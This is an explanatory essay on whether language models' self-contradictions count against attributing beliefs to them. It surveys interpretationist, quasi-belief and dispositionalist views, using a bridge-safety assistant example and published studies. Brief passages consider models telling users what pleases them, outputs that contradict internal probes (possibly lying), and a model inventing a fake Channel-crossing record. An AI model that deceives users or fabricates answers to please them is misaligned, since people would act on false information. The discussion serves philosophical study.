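# Whether inconsistency undermines attributing beliefs to language models

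## The argument from inconsistency against model belief

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text and generates text by repeatedly choosing one. People who use chatbots built on language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, naturally say that the model knows the capital of France or thinks a plan is risky. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether these statements are ever literally true.

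One reason to doubt that language models have beliefs is that they contradict themselves. A model may reverse its answer when the user rewords the question, asks again or pushes back. Some philosophers hold that a system must be fairly coherent to have any beliefs, and if they are right, enough contradiction would show that a model has none. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that models represent the world, but they call instability "potentially the most serious threat" to the idea that models have beliefs and desires.

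The worry goes back at least to GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020. The forum post *GPT-3, belief, and consistency* compared the model to a library, where it doesn't matter if two books contradict each other because the library believes neither of them. Commenters replied that people often contradict themselves and still have beliefs.

### How a language model produces an answer

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, gives the example of the string "long explanations of AI are", after which a model might assign 0.4 to "dull", 0.3 to "fascinating" and 0.3 to "irrelevant". A further rule then picks a word. Greedy selection takes the most probable token, so it always picks "dull". Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities,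 so "dull" comes up about four times in ten, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely words. The system adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again, until the answer is complete.

A model's context is all the text it has received or written so far in one conversation or task. It includes the user's messages and often instructions that the user never sees. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, describes a simple version of such instructions, a hidden opening that presents what follows as a dialogue between a person and a clever, knowledgeable AI agent. The model then supplies the agent's lines. A persona is a character that a model takes on in a context, with its own typical opinions and manner. Training also shapes the persona. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe two stages of training.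 In pretraining, the network learns to predict text from an internet-scale collection. In post-training, developers train it further on sample conversations and on human rankings of its replies.

Training fixes a model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the others, and they stay fixed while people use the model. The same weights can still give different answers, either because the model chooses its words partly at random or because the context differs, even by one word. Randomness has a larger effect in models that write out their reasoning before answering, since an early random choice can change the rest of the reasoning. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about the same case several times and then report a probability. About half of the variation in the reported probabilities was associated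 with which piece of reasoning the model had written.

### What calling something a belief claims

To call a state a belief is to claim that it represents the world as being some way, and so can be right or wrong, and that it guides what the believer says, infers and does. Someone who believes that a bridge is safe will say so if asked, will infer that the school bus can use it, and will cross it to get to the other side. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Goldstein and Levinstein quote, holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it, along with one's other beliefs, were true.

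A model needs more than representations to have beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) grants that models have representational states and asks what would make any of them beliefs, since minds that have beliefs also have other representations. Its answer appeals to the standards of correctness that govern belief. If a bridge is standing, someone who believes it has collapsed is mistaken, while someone who only imagines its collapse is not. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four tests for a belief-like state inside a model: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use in producing the output. An argument that rests on coherence alone therefore leaves out the other three.

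Belief comes in two forms. An outright belief is all-or-nothing, so a person either believes that a bridge is safe or does not. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. An engineer might have a credence of 0.9 that the bridge is safe. Outright beliefs are consistent if they could all be true together. Coherence is a broader standard that also requires credences to obey the rules of probability, and beliefs and choices to fit together.

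### Six kinds of inconsistency

"The model contradicts itself" can mean several things, and they don't all count equally against attributing beliefs to it. Suppose a haulage firm uses a language model as an assistant, and the model has an inspection report on an old road bridge in its context. A dispatcher wants to know whether a ten-tonne lorry can cross the bridge safely.

Suppose the dispatcher asks the same question in ten fresh conversations and gets seven yeses and three noes. Real models also show this inconsistency between repeated samples. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash 200 times whether a salt flat in Argentina lies south of a river in India, and it wrongly answered no 126 times. Taken alone, this inconsistency is weak evidence against belief, because a system with a steady credence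 of 0.7 could produce the dispatcher's results by answering yes at random seven times in ten.

Now suppose the original wording gets a steady yes, while "Can a ten-tonne lorry cross without danger?" gets a steady no. Chance can't explain this inconsistency. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) counts paraphrase among the changes under which researchers have repeatedly found that models' factual judgments vary. But the test works only if the paraphrase preserves the question's meaning. "Without danger" is arguably a stricter standard than "safely", so a careful engineer might answer the two questions differently.

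Inconsistency between logically related answers is harder to excuse, as when the assistant confirms that the bridge can carry ten tonnes but denies that it can carry eight. Arcuschin and colleagues tested for this with 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", where giving the same answer to both is a contradiction. They asked models from six developers each question ten times, and flagged a pair only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors followed a general lean towards Yes or No. They flagged about 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and two pairs (0.04%) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, though both models are now old.

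The assistant's yes may also turn into a no when the dispatcher writes "Are you sure? That sounds wrong to me." This is inconsistency between contexts or under pressure. A changed answer counts as inconsistent only when the difference between the contexts is irrelevant to the bridge. If the dispatcher mentions a fresh crack, the new answer is good reasoning, because a believer ought to change its mind when it learns something. Credences also depend on context. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), the credences that models report in separate conversations frequently break the rules of probability, whereas stronger models are mostly coherent within a single conversation.

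A fifth sort of conflict is between what the model says and what it chooses. Smolin and Wilder give the example of a model that puts an event at 60% and then turns down a bet on it at 2:1. If the event is the bridge passing its next inspection, and the bet wins two points if it passes and loses one if it fails, the expected gain is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points. Anyone who cares only about expected points should accept at any credence above one third. Someone who dislikes risk might still refuse, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge. The stakes matter too. It is sensible to send a lorry the long way round a bridge that is 95% likely to hold. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) adds that acting on one's credences is separate from having credences that obey the probability rules, since an agent could act faithfully on credences that break them.

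The remaining kind is inconsistency between output and internal state. For example, the assistant writes that the bridge is safe while a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property such as truth from a model's internal activity, indicates the opposite. Such a mismatch could mean, among other things, that the model is lying or that the probe is faulty. The internal state can also change while the answers stay consistent with each other, which *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) calls implicit inconsistency. The paper uses a game in which the model secretly picks an item and answers yes-or-no questions about it, and the internal state can drift to a different item even though every answer agrees with the earlier ones.

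### The argument, step by step

The argument itself is short.

1. A system has beliefs only if its answers, choices and internal states reach a certain degree of coherence.
2. Language models fall short of that degree.
3. So language models do not have beliefs.

The conclusion follows if "that degree" is the same in both premises, but it can easily shift between them. Step 1 is most plausible when the required degree is modest, because an interpreter could not ascribe any beliefs to a system that answered entirely at random. Step 2 is easiest to establish when the required degree is perfect consistency, which no human reaches. Anyone who defends the argument has to name one standard that ordinary people meet and models do not.

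The conclusion also needs a clear scope. The assistant could answer inconsistently about the bridge but consistently about the capital of France. Its inconsistency would then suggest that it has no belief about the bridge. Concluding that it has no beliefs at all would require either evidence that it is inconsistent on all topics or a theory on which lacking a belief about one topic rules out having beliefs about any other.

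Goldstein comes closest to making the whole argument, and he supports step 2 by appealing to how models work rather than to experiments. He proposes that even a model with flawless probabilities will give inconsistent answers. Suppose the bridge has at most one fault, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked whether the fault is in the deck, 0.4 when asked whether it is in a pier, and 0.8 when asked whether it is in one or the other. These probabilities are coherent, but greedy selection turns them into no, no and yes, which cannot all be true. Sampling can also produce contradictions. If the model answers yes to "Is the bridge safe?" with probability p and yes to "Is the bridge unsafe?" with probability 1 − p, two independent draws contradict each other with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 48% when p is 0.6 and about 2% when p is 0.99.

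Goldstein concludes that incoherence of this sort may push models below the baseline that belief requires. The hedge is appropriate, because a sensible person with the same credences who had to answer each question yes or no might well say no, no and yes too.

### Objections that do not turn on inconsistency

Several other well-known arguments against model belief would apply even to a model that never contradicted itself. Shanahan argues that a bare language model only predicts sequences. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda, and he thinks that confusing the two is a category mistake. Millière and Buckner reply that it is a fallacy to conclude that a model only predicts because its training rewarded prediction, since the objective that shaped a system doesn't fully describe what the system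 does.

The grounding objection is that a system trained only on text has never connected its words to the things they stand for, much as nobody could learn a first language from a dictionary alone. Giving the model cameras and a robot arm might answer that objection, but the model could still contradict itself as often as before. Whether a model is conscious is also a separate question, which perfect coherence would not settle. The argument from rationality, by the philosophers Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang, is closer to the argument from inconsistency, and concludes that models do not think. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, reply that the argument from rationality fails and that models might think in a purely associative, arational way.

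### Where a critic can resist

A critic can reject step 1 and hold that belief needs little or no coherence. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) itself expects a believer to show some kind of logical consistency, but it notes that many of the stricter definitions of belief exclude people's real beliefs. Smolin and Wilder similarly point out that humans are subject to framing effects and break probability rules. Defenders of step 1 reply that people are still partly coherent, and that with no standard at all the library would count as a believer too. Interpretationists hold that to have a belief is to be best explained by an interpretation that ascribes it. They have a principled reason to require some coherence, because the principle of charity says that an interpreter must ascribe mostly true and mostly coherent beliefs.

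Step 2 can be challenged on the facts. Smolin and Wilder gave models sixteen differently framed questions and decisions about each of several hundred cases. For the most capable models, a single inferred number per case predicted most of the responses well, but it predicted weaker models' responses much less well. Evidence from 2023 chatbots may therefore be a poor guide to current ones. However, the study used tidy decision problems with two possible answers, where one would expect models to appear most consistent.

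Someone can accept every reported contradiction and still doubt that the contradictions are evidence about belief. Millière and Buckner apply the old distinction between competence and performance to models: a system can fail a task for reasons unrelated to the capacity under test, such as a badly worded question. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model with stable beliefs might give unstable answers because it aims to please whoever is asking, in which case the contradictions would be signs of lying. But if such a defence implies that no pattern of answers could count against a belief, then no pattern could count in its favour either, and anyone who uses the defence needs to say what would count as evidence.

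Finally, the argument assumes that the inconsistent answers come from a single believer. Goldstein and Levinstein raise the possibility that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Goldstein likewise separates the agent of the model from the agent of the context, and notes that his results are mainly a problem for the former. Others assign beliefs to the persona. If each conversation has its own agent, the dispatcher's ten conversations would contain ten believers, each lasting only as long as its conversation. Seven of them would believe the bridge is safe, but the different answers across conversations would not make any one of them inconsistent. Contradictions within a single conversation would still need explaining.

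## Why interpretationists require beliefs to be coherent

According to step 1 of the argument from inconsistency, having beliefs requires some degree of coherence. It is easy to agree that contradictory beliefs are bad, but harder to see why someone with enough of them would have no beliefs at all, rather than many false ones.

Interpretationists hold that to have beliefs is to be best explained as having them. On this view, a creature whose words and actions fit no interpretation has no beliefs. Donald Davidson, Daniel Dennett and David Lewis each developed a version of the view in the 1970s, and the versions differ in what they require.

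### Davidson's interpreter

In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Davidson imagined someone who has to make sense of a speaker without a dictionary or any idea of what the speaker thinks. Her starting evidence is that she can tell when the speaker accepts a sentence as true, but she doesn't yet know what it means. In Davidson's example, a German speaker called Kurt accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining near him. The obvious guess is that the sentence means it is raining.

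But Kurt accepts the sentence because of both what it means and what he believes, and the interpreter knows neither. Perhaps "Es regnet" means that the sun is shining, and whenever it rains, Kurt believes that the sun is shining. This hypothesis fits everything she has heard. Hearing more sentences won't help by itself, because each one adds another unknown meaning and another unknown belief.

Davidson's solution is to hold belief constant and solve for meaning. The interpreter assumes that Kurt is mostly right about things he can plainly see, and can then work out what his sentences mean by matching them to the weather. This assumption is the principle of charity. The name is a little misleading because ordinary charity is optional, whereas an interpreter who doesn't make this assumption can't find out what Kurt believes.

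Davidson's interpreter relies on consistency even before she matches sentences with the weather, when she looks for words that work like "not", "and" and "all". She can recognise a word for "not" only because people who accept a sentence generally reject the same sentence with that word added. If Kurt accepted both sentences on every subject, she should conclude that she had mistranslated the word, and she would have no grounds for saying that he believes contradictions.

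Davidson also thought that a person can be wrong about something only if many of their other beliefs about it are true. A man who thinks that an old iron bridge is steel has a false belief about the bridge. But if he also thinks that it is alive, that it weighs nothing and that people eat it, it is no longer clear that he is thinking about a bridge.

So far the argument concerns only what an interpreter can find out. Davidson needs a further claim to conclude that an uninterpretable creature has no beliefs, rather than beliefs that nobody can identify. He claimed in a later paper that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to learn about what someone believes. Representationalists reject this. They hold that a belief is an internal representation that plays the right part in thought, and that a creature might have such representations even if its behaviour was incoherent.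 Davidson's side can ask what would make one of those representations a belief about bridges rather than barges, if nothing the creature says or does connects it with either. A representationalist would have to find the answer inside the creature or in its history. Much of the dispute over step 1 is about whether such an answer exists.

Davidson's account of interpretation fits language models awkwardly, because their interpreter doesn't have to decode their language from scratch. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe a crude program that takes a sentence about Shakespeare and replaces his name with one drawn at random. It might print "Plato was born in 1564". The program doesn't believe this false sentence, but the sentence is still meaningful because its words and grammar come from people who used them meaningfully. A model's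 words could likewise have their ordinary meanings even if the model believes nothing. So the interpreter of a model already knows what its words mean, but she still has to work out which sentences it accepts as true and which it merely writes. To do that, she has to look at how its sentences fit with one another and with what it does.

### What Dennett and Lewis ask for

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that the thing will do what it was built to do. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will act on the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation. Predicting a chess computer's moves from the physical stance is impractical, and the design stance requires knowledge of its program, but a player can often predict them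 well by working out the best move. For Dennett, any system has beliefs if we can reliably predict much of what it does from the intentional stance, even if it has no language. He was willing to count a thermostat as a very minor case.

In a 1974 paper also called "Radical Interpretation", Lewis supposed that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl and asked what then settles his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. One of Lewis's constraints is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Another is a revised principle of charity, which assumes that Karl believes what a reasonable person would believe after a life like his, rather than that he is mostly right. If Karl has read a forged report that a bridge is safe, Lewis's interpreter expects him to believe it. Lewis's principle would likewise let an interpreter attribute to a language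 model popular misconceptions that appeared in its training text.

Suppose the haulage firm's assistant says that a lorry can cross "safely" but denies that it can cross "without danger". This one contradiction would not lead Davidson, Dennett or Lewis to stop attributing beliefs to the assistant. Davidson's interpreter would first suspect the translation and ask whether the assistant uses "danger" more broadly than the dispatcher does. Dennett would ask whether attributing some belief to the assistant still predicts which routes it recommends. Lewis would look for something in the assistant's evidence that would lead a reasonable agent to answer this way.

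Lewis also thought that a state could count as pain in a madman, even if it had none of pain's usual causes and effects in him, because it has them in other people. By the same reasoning, a hopelessly confused person might still have beliefs. It is less clear that this reasoning applies to a language model, because it is hard to say whether the model's population would be earlier versions of itself, other companies' models, or the people who wrote its training text.

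### Why there has to be a norm

The standard argument that interpreters need an assumption about rationality is that, without one, they could fit any behaviour by attributing sufficiently bizarre beliefs and desires. Wilder, a computer scientist who blogs about the psychology of language models, makes this argument.

Suppose the assistant sends a lorry over the old bridge. Let a safe crossing be worth 1 to it, a collapse −9, and staying put 0. If its credence that the bridge will hold is p, the expected value of crossing is p − 9(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 0.9. Given these desires, the choice fits an assistant that trusts the bridge. But if a collapse is worth 9 and a safe crossing −1, crossing is the better choice whenever p is *below* 0.9, so the same choice fits an assistant that doubts the bridge and wants the lorry in the river.

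A larger body of choices narrows this down, provided that the choices cohere. Wilder points to a theorem of the statistician Leonard Savage. If an agent's preferences obey certain rules of consistency, the agent must choose as if it were maximising expected value according to some assignment of probabilities, and those probabilities can be called its beliefs. By contrast, an observer can't use a completely disordered agent's response to one situation to predict its response to the next, and Wilder thinks such an agent has no beliefs. This is one of the clearest arguments for step 1, because it shows that an observer can infer an agent's credences from its choices only if those choices cohere.

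But consistency alone is a weak requirement. If the assistant says yes to one wording and no to another, an interpreter can claim that it believes bridges weaken when people mention danger, or that it likes variety. Either claim makes the answers consistent, and either could be revised to fit the next surprising answer. So interpretationists need to add that the ascribed attitudes should be reasonable, as Lewis did, or that they should predict behaviour the interpreter hasn't yet seen. An erratic system fails these further requirements, even though some consistent set of attitudes always fits its past behaviour.

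In *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman combine the two ideas in a definition written with chatbots in mind. They say that a system has the beliefs that predict its actions well on the assumption that it is rational. The assumption of rationality rules out attributing a passion for variety to the system, and incoherent answers make it harder to find beliefs that predict well. If the dispatcher supposes that the assistant believes the bridge is safe and wants to inform him, he should expect a yes however he words the question, so each no counts against the supposition.

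### How much incoherence is too much

None of these philosophers gives a numerical threshold. Davidson asks for beliefs that are largely consistent and largely true, and Dennett asks for reliable prediction, but both standards leave many cases doubtful. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, illustrate this with a series of worsening answers to the question "What is the capital of Missouri?" The first is Jefferson City, which is correct, and the second is St. Louis, an ordinary mistake. The answers then move to Omaha, Los Angeles, Moscow, Nigeria, the Andromeda galaxy, grilled cheese sandwiches and finally gibberish. At some point a listener stops thinking that the speaker is bad at geography and starts thinking that the speaker didn't understand the question, but listeners would disagree about where that point is.

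Step 1 can be true even if its boundary is vague. Some men are bald, although nobody can say exactly how many hairs a bald man may have. But because of the vagueness, critics of model belief can use step 1 to reach a firm conclusion only about systems very far down the series.

The boundary is also hard to draw because, as Davidson argued, irrationality makes sense only against a mostly rational background. Suppose the assistant declares the bridge unsafe and then routes a lorry over it. To call this irrational, the dispatcher has to assume that the assistant believes what it declared and wants the lorry to survive. Cappelen and Dever similarly point out that confirmation bias is a tendency to protect one's existing beliefs, so only a believer can have it. Nothing can therefore be completely irrational, and someone who describes a chatbot as wildly irrational has already granted it some beliefs.

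A critic can report a model's contradictions without conceding that it has beliefs, as long as the critic doesn't call the model irrational. Library books can contradict one another without the library believing anything.

Cappelen and Dever try to set the threshold for having beliefs by comparison with people. They argue that it can't be so high that humans fail to meet it, and they take an eight-year-old as their standard. Eight-year-olds contradict themselves, make things up and wander off in the middle of a question, yet nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. If a model does no worse, its errors are no reason to deny it beliefs either.

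Cappelen and Dever point out that a child's success rate depends on the questions, and would be close to perfect if we asked only for plans to eat a candy bar. Models beat eight-year-olds on many sets of questions and lose to them on others, and nothing in the idea of belief determines which set is the right one. They conclude that critics need to explain which failures matter and why. That seems fair, although defenders who cite a model's successes need to give a similar explanation.

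Lederman and Mahowald offer the most usable criterion. An explanation in terms of beliefs and desires is good if it does well enough on accuracy, power (it makes predictions in many independently specifiable circumstances) and tractability (its predictions are easy to work out). The standard may depend on the rival explanations. Explaining an apple's fall by its desire to reach the ground is tractable, but that desire predicts nothing else, and gravity is a better explanation. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, followed simple canned rules, and describing it as a lookup table predicts its blunders, while attributing beliefs to it does not. On this approach, a system is too incoherent to have beliefs when another tractable description predicts its behavior better. This sets no numerical threshold for incoherence, but it lets the two sides compare how well their descriptions predict what the system does.

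### The interpretationist case for language models

By this standard, Lederman and Mahowald think interpretationists already have a case for ascribing beliefs to models. Suppose someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks for some facts about Lu. The model may answer that Lu is human, does research, holds office hours and reads French. A complete explanation of these answers would involve the training data and billions of weights, and nobody could use it to predict the next answer. But anyone can predict answers using the explanation that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history. Explanations of this kind also work when the model makes things up. If it says without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, one can predict that it will also say Lu's office is in Cambridge.

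Lederman and Mahowald also argue from names. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe the person's life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, sat on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though nobody had used it for him before. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to someone with it. So either the model had something like an intention, or the theory needs revising, or the name didn't refer to anyone. Lederman and Mahowald take the example as some evidence that models have attitudes, though they have some sympathy with the reply that the name didn't refer.

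They admit that models are often inconsistent and sometimes get things right for the wrong reasons. They compare these cases to shivering and slips of the tongue, which we explain by biology rather than by beliefs. People who make such slips still have beliefs, because beliefs explain enough of their other behavior.

Cappelen and Dever take a different route to a bolder conclusion, that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent. On the basis of what they call simple observation, they hold that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. They then argue that having one mental state brings others with it. Anything that reliably and correctly answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows things believes them. Answering is also an action, and actions come with intentions and goals. They present this as an argument from evidence. Interpretationists hold that behaving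 in this way is what having beliefs consists in, but Cappelen and Dever don't claim this, so they can admit that a system might behave like a believer and have no beliefs.

One could reject the first step, the inference from a model's knowledge to its beliefs. *Are language models rational?* finds this inference too simple to persuade, because someone who doubts that any of a model's internal states is a belief will also doubt that the model knows anything. Cappelen and Dever reply that teachers routinely infer knowledge from correct answers, and that without knowledge a long run of correct answers would look like a fluke. But a well-made index also gives correct answers without knowing anything, and its success is no fluke, because people who knew things compiled it.

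Interpretationists support their starting observation by claiming that humans are very good at telling things with minds from things without them. They would put the success rate above 99%, since almost nobody thinks a refrigerator has beliefs. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues more cautiously that ordinary practice gives a defeasible reason to ascribe undemanding states such as belief and desire to models, and it is more cautious still about consciousness. However, people built up this record in a world where fluent conversation came from other people. Developers train models on human writing, so we would expect a model to converse fluently whether or not it believes anything. People's success with refrigerators is therefore little evidence that they can judge whether a model has beliefs.

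Inconsistency is the obvious threat to Cappelen and Dever's observation, and they devote a chapter to it. In one example, they asked an old ChatGPT model, version 3.5, for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot. It replied that someone named Dave Yeates had walked the exposed seabed in 1975 in about five hours and two minutes. When they then asked whether anyone could cross the Channel on foot, it answered no and explained why. They suggest that ChatGPT has a powerful compulsion to do as it is told, so it gives a bad answer when a question has no good one.

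This explanation might be right, but the need for a norm gives us reason to be wary of it, because it rescues a belief from a contradiction by adding a new desire. Attributing this desire is justified if it also predicts other behavior. A model with a compulsion to answer should invent answers to other questions that contain false assumptions, and should stop when the user says it may reject the question. If it doesn't, the compulsion explains its behavior no better than a desire to fall explains why an apple falls.

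### Quasi-beliefs and the consistent core

According to David Chalmers, most philosophers don't accept that being interpretable as a believer is enough for being one. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he therefore proposes the notion of *quasi-belief*, to keep the useful part of interpretationism without the controversial part. A system has a quasi-belief that something is so if its behaviour is interpretable, on an appropriate scheme, as that of a believer. Interpretationists define belief the same way, but Chalmers is only defining a new term, and he leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. A programmer who wants to know whether a model takes itself to be writing code for Linux or for Windows only needs to ask about its quasi-beliefs.

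Chalmers says that it takes little to have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the shape of the flat. Quasi-beliefs are a good test of how much coherence interpretation requires, because they don't also require consciousness, inner representation or a humanlike mind. Chalmers considers the objection that language models are too unstable to have even quasi-beliefs. He replies that "a core of consistency is enough" for interpretation to begin, and that current models have enough of a core to support a fairly extensive set of quasi-beliefs. He concedes that in some domains models are too inconsistent to have them.

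The concession implies that, even on the least demanding notion of belief available, a system that is inconsistent enough about a subject has no beliefs about it. Chalmers accepts a version of step 1 but disputes how widely step 2 applies.

Congdon, in a blog post on Chalmers's paper, objects that the core may appear only in the situations people happen to look at. Models usually run as helpful assistants, and in that role they give consistent answers. Congdon says that telling a model to act as a villain immediately reverses its quasi-beliefs. He thinks a state that a single prompt can reverse is better described as a prediction about the present context than as a psychological state. He grants that some preferences persist across contexts, such as the concern for animal welfare in Claude models, but finds few of them.

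The villain is a weak example because an interpreter who knows that the user asked for a villain will take the villain's lines as a performance, just as an actor who plays a poisoner hasn't changed his mind about poison. (Chalmers himself ascribes quasi-beliefs to the thread of one conversation rather than to the model as a whole, which also changes whose inconsistency is in question.) Congdon's objection has more force when a reworded question or a different opening instruction changes the answer, because no performance explains the change.

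The worry also has a statistical version that doesn't depend on personas. Imagine a machine that answers every yes-or-no question by tossing a coin. Suppose we ask it about twenty topics, with three wordings of each question. The chance that all three answers on a topic agree is ¼ (⅛ for three yeses plus ⅛ for three noes), so on average it will answer consistently on five of the twenty topics. Someone who picked out those five afterwards could claim to have found a consistent core, even though the answers agreed only by chance.

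The interpreter can distinguish a real core of consistent answers from a lucky one by asking again. If the interpreter puts three new wordings to the coin-tosser on each of its five good topics, the chance that all three answers match the earlier ones is ⅛ per topic, so on average fewer than one of the five topics will stay consistent. A real core would stay consistent. Chalmers's claim is therefore testable, and the experiments that infer a latent belief from some of a model's answers and use it to predict others are tests of roughly this kind. The claim would still hold if a model's consistency came from post-training and covered only the subjects its developers cared about. People are consistent about multiplication because they were drilled in it, and they still have beliefs about it.

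### One topic or all of them

Inconsistent answers on one subject need not count against a model's beliefs on others. Lederman and Mahowald treat this as a matter of degree. If a model gave radically inconsistent answers about Lu, at some point the hypothesis that it has beliefs would stop explaining those answers well. But interpretationists would deny that it has any beliefs only if its answers were this inconsistent on every subject. This fits with Chalmers's talk of domains. It also fits with Dennett's approach, since a strategy that predicts a system's moves in chess but not in bridge still supports attributing beliefs about chess.

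Davidson held that beliefs come in groups, because each gets its content from its relations to others. Nobody can believe that a bridge is safe without believing a good deal about weight, crossing and falling. This view gives critics their best chance of extending their conclusion beyond the topic on which a model is inconsistent. If inconsistency rules out attributing beliefs about the bridge to a model, perhaps it rules out attributing the related beliefs too.

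An inconsistency puts more of an assistant's beliefs in doubt when it involves a more basic concept. An assistant that wavers over whether a particular bridge is safe may still have genuine beliefs about bridges, as an undecided engineer does. An assistant that says the bridge can bear ten tonnes but not eight misunderstands weight, which also puts in doubt its beliefs about lorries, cranes and luggage. If an assistant couldn't use "not", its beliefs on every subject would be in doubt, because Davidson's interpreter relies on the logical words to get started.

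So a critic who wants to show that models have no beliefs at all has to find either inconsistency on nearly every topic or a breakdown in how models use the vocabulary that all topics share. The reversed comparisons that Arcuschin and colleagues collected come closest to such a breakdown, since a model that answers yes to both "Is A bigger than B?" and "Is B bigger than A?" seems not to understand "bigger". But they flagged only a small minority of pairs even for GPT-4o-mini, and an interpreter could easily work out what the model means by "bigger" from the rest.

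Goldstein's argument from how models choose words has the right scope, since it applies to every subject. But the incoherence he has in mind is a departure from ideal rationality, and no interpretationist requires believers to be ideally rational. An agent whose probabilities are slightly incoherent on every subject can still be easy to predict from its beliefs. Most people are like that, and interpretationists designed their account of belief to fit them.

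## Theories that allow a believer to be inconsistent

Interpretationists require believers to be coherent because they think having beliefs consists in making sense to an interpreter. Anyone who thinks belief consists in something else may be able to require less coherence, in which case step 1 of the argument from inconsistency is weaker or false.

### Belief as a profile of dispositions

Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak and react as a believer of it would. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, compares beliefs to personality traits. Something in an extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but being an extravert is just being outgoing. Likewise, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them, and think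 less of a friend's taste for wearing them.

These dispositions hold only when other things are equal. Someone who hates plaid dungarees may keep quiet in front of a sensitive friend who has just bought some, and may even wear a pair to put off an unwanted suitor. Neither action counts against the belief, and wearing the dungarees makes sense only because of it.

Some people are outgoing with friends and silent at work, and it would be odd to insist that they are really one or the other. Schwitzgebel thinks beliefs can be mixed in the same way. In one of his examples, which Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) discuss in *Against dispositionalism*, someone receives an email saying that a bridge will be out, sets off along the route that crosses it anyway, and remembers the email only on approaching the bridge. During the drive, this person is partly like someone who believes the bridge is out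 and partly like someone who doesn't. Schwitzgebel calls this in-between believing.

A mixed state can also last for years. Juliet, another of his characters, has studied the evidence that the races are equally intelligent and argues for it sincerely. Yet when she helps hire an office manager, the black applicants never seem to her the most capable, even if they are. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel says it isn't quite right to credit people with a belief they endorse but don't live by.

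On this view, no threshold of incoherence separates systems with beliefs from systems without them. If the haulage firm's assistant contradicts itself about the bridge, it less closely fits the profile of someone who believes the bridge is safe, but this doesn't affect whether it believes that Paris is in France. But Schwitzgebel requires a believer to show the right pattern robustly across many situations. A system whose answers on a topic had no pattern would fit no profile on that topic, so he weakens step 1 but doesn't reject it.

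### Belief* and the model that says yes 80% of the time

Schwitzgebel's profiles include conscious experiences, such as surprise at finding the bridge closed. Something with no experiences could therefore be at best an in-between believer, however consistent its answers. He defines a substitute, belief*, which leaves out the experiences, so that he can discuss machines without first settling whether they are conscious.

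He gives five conditions for a language model. Applied to the assistant, they say that it believes* that the bridge is safe if:

- it consistently says so when someone asks directly;
- it frequently says so when the point bears on something else it is writing, such as a delivery plan;
- it rarely denies it, claims not to know, or denies something that plainly follows from it;
- it commonly draws the obvious conclusions from it when they matter to what it is writing;
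- these dispositions stay fairly stable until evidence against the claim turns up.

The last condition allows a change of mind over a fresh crack, but not under mere pressure.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel judged that language models did not generally meet these conditions. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes the reverse. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, counted along the row, and then gave the correct answer, cobalt, in the same reply. The waffle example is weak evidence, since many people have no settled preference and would waver too. The manganese reply is better evidence, because a person who knew the answer would be unlikely to give both. He found the models very stable on widely known facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. These models are now old, but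 the method of judging models topic by topic doesn't depend on which ones he used.

If the dispatcher asks in twenty wordings whether the bridge is safe and the assistant says yes to sixteen, dispositionalism has no rule for whether 80% is enough for belief. It matters which four wordings led it to deny that the bridge is safe. If they were leading questions, such as "surely you'd agree it's a death trap?", other things weren't equal, and the denials might count against the belief no more than politeness about dungarees does. If they were ordinary wordings that meant the same as the other sixteen, nothing excuses the denials and the assistant fails the first condition.

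The assistant's other behaviour also matters. One that says yes to 80% of the wordings and always sends lorries over the bridge fits the profile better than one that says yes just as often but sends half of them another way. Being in between believing and not believing is also different from being 80% sure. An assistant that was 80% sure would say "probably" under every wording, whereas this one confidently says yes to some and no to others.

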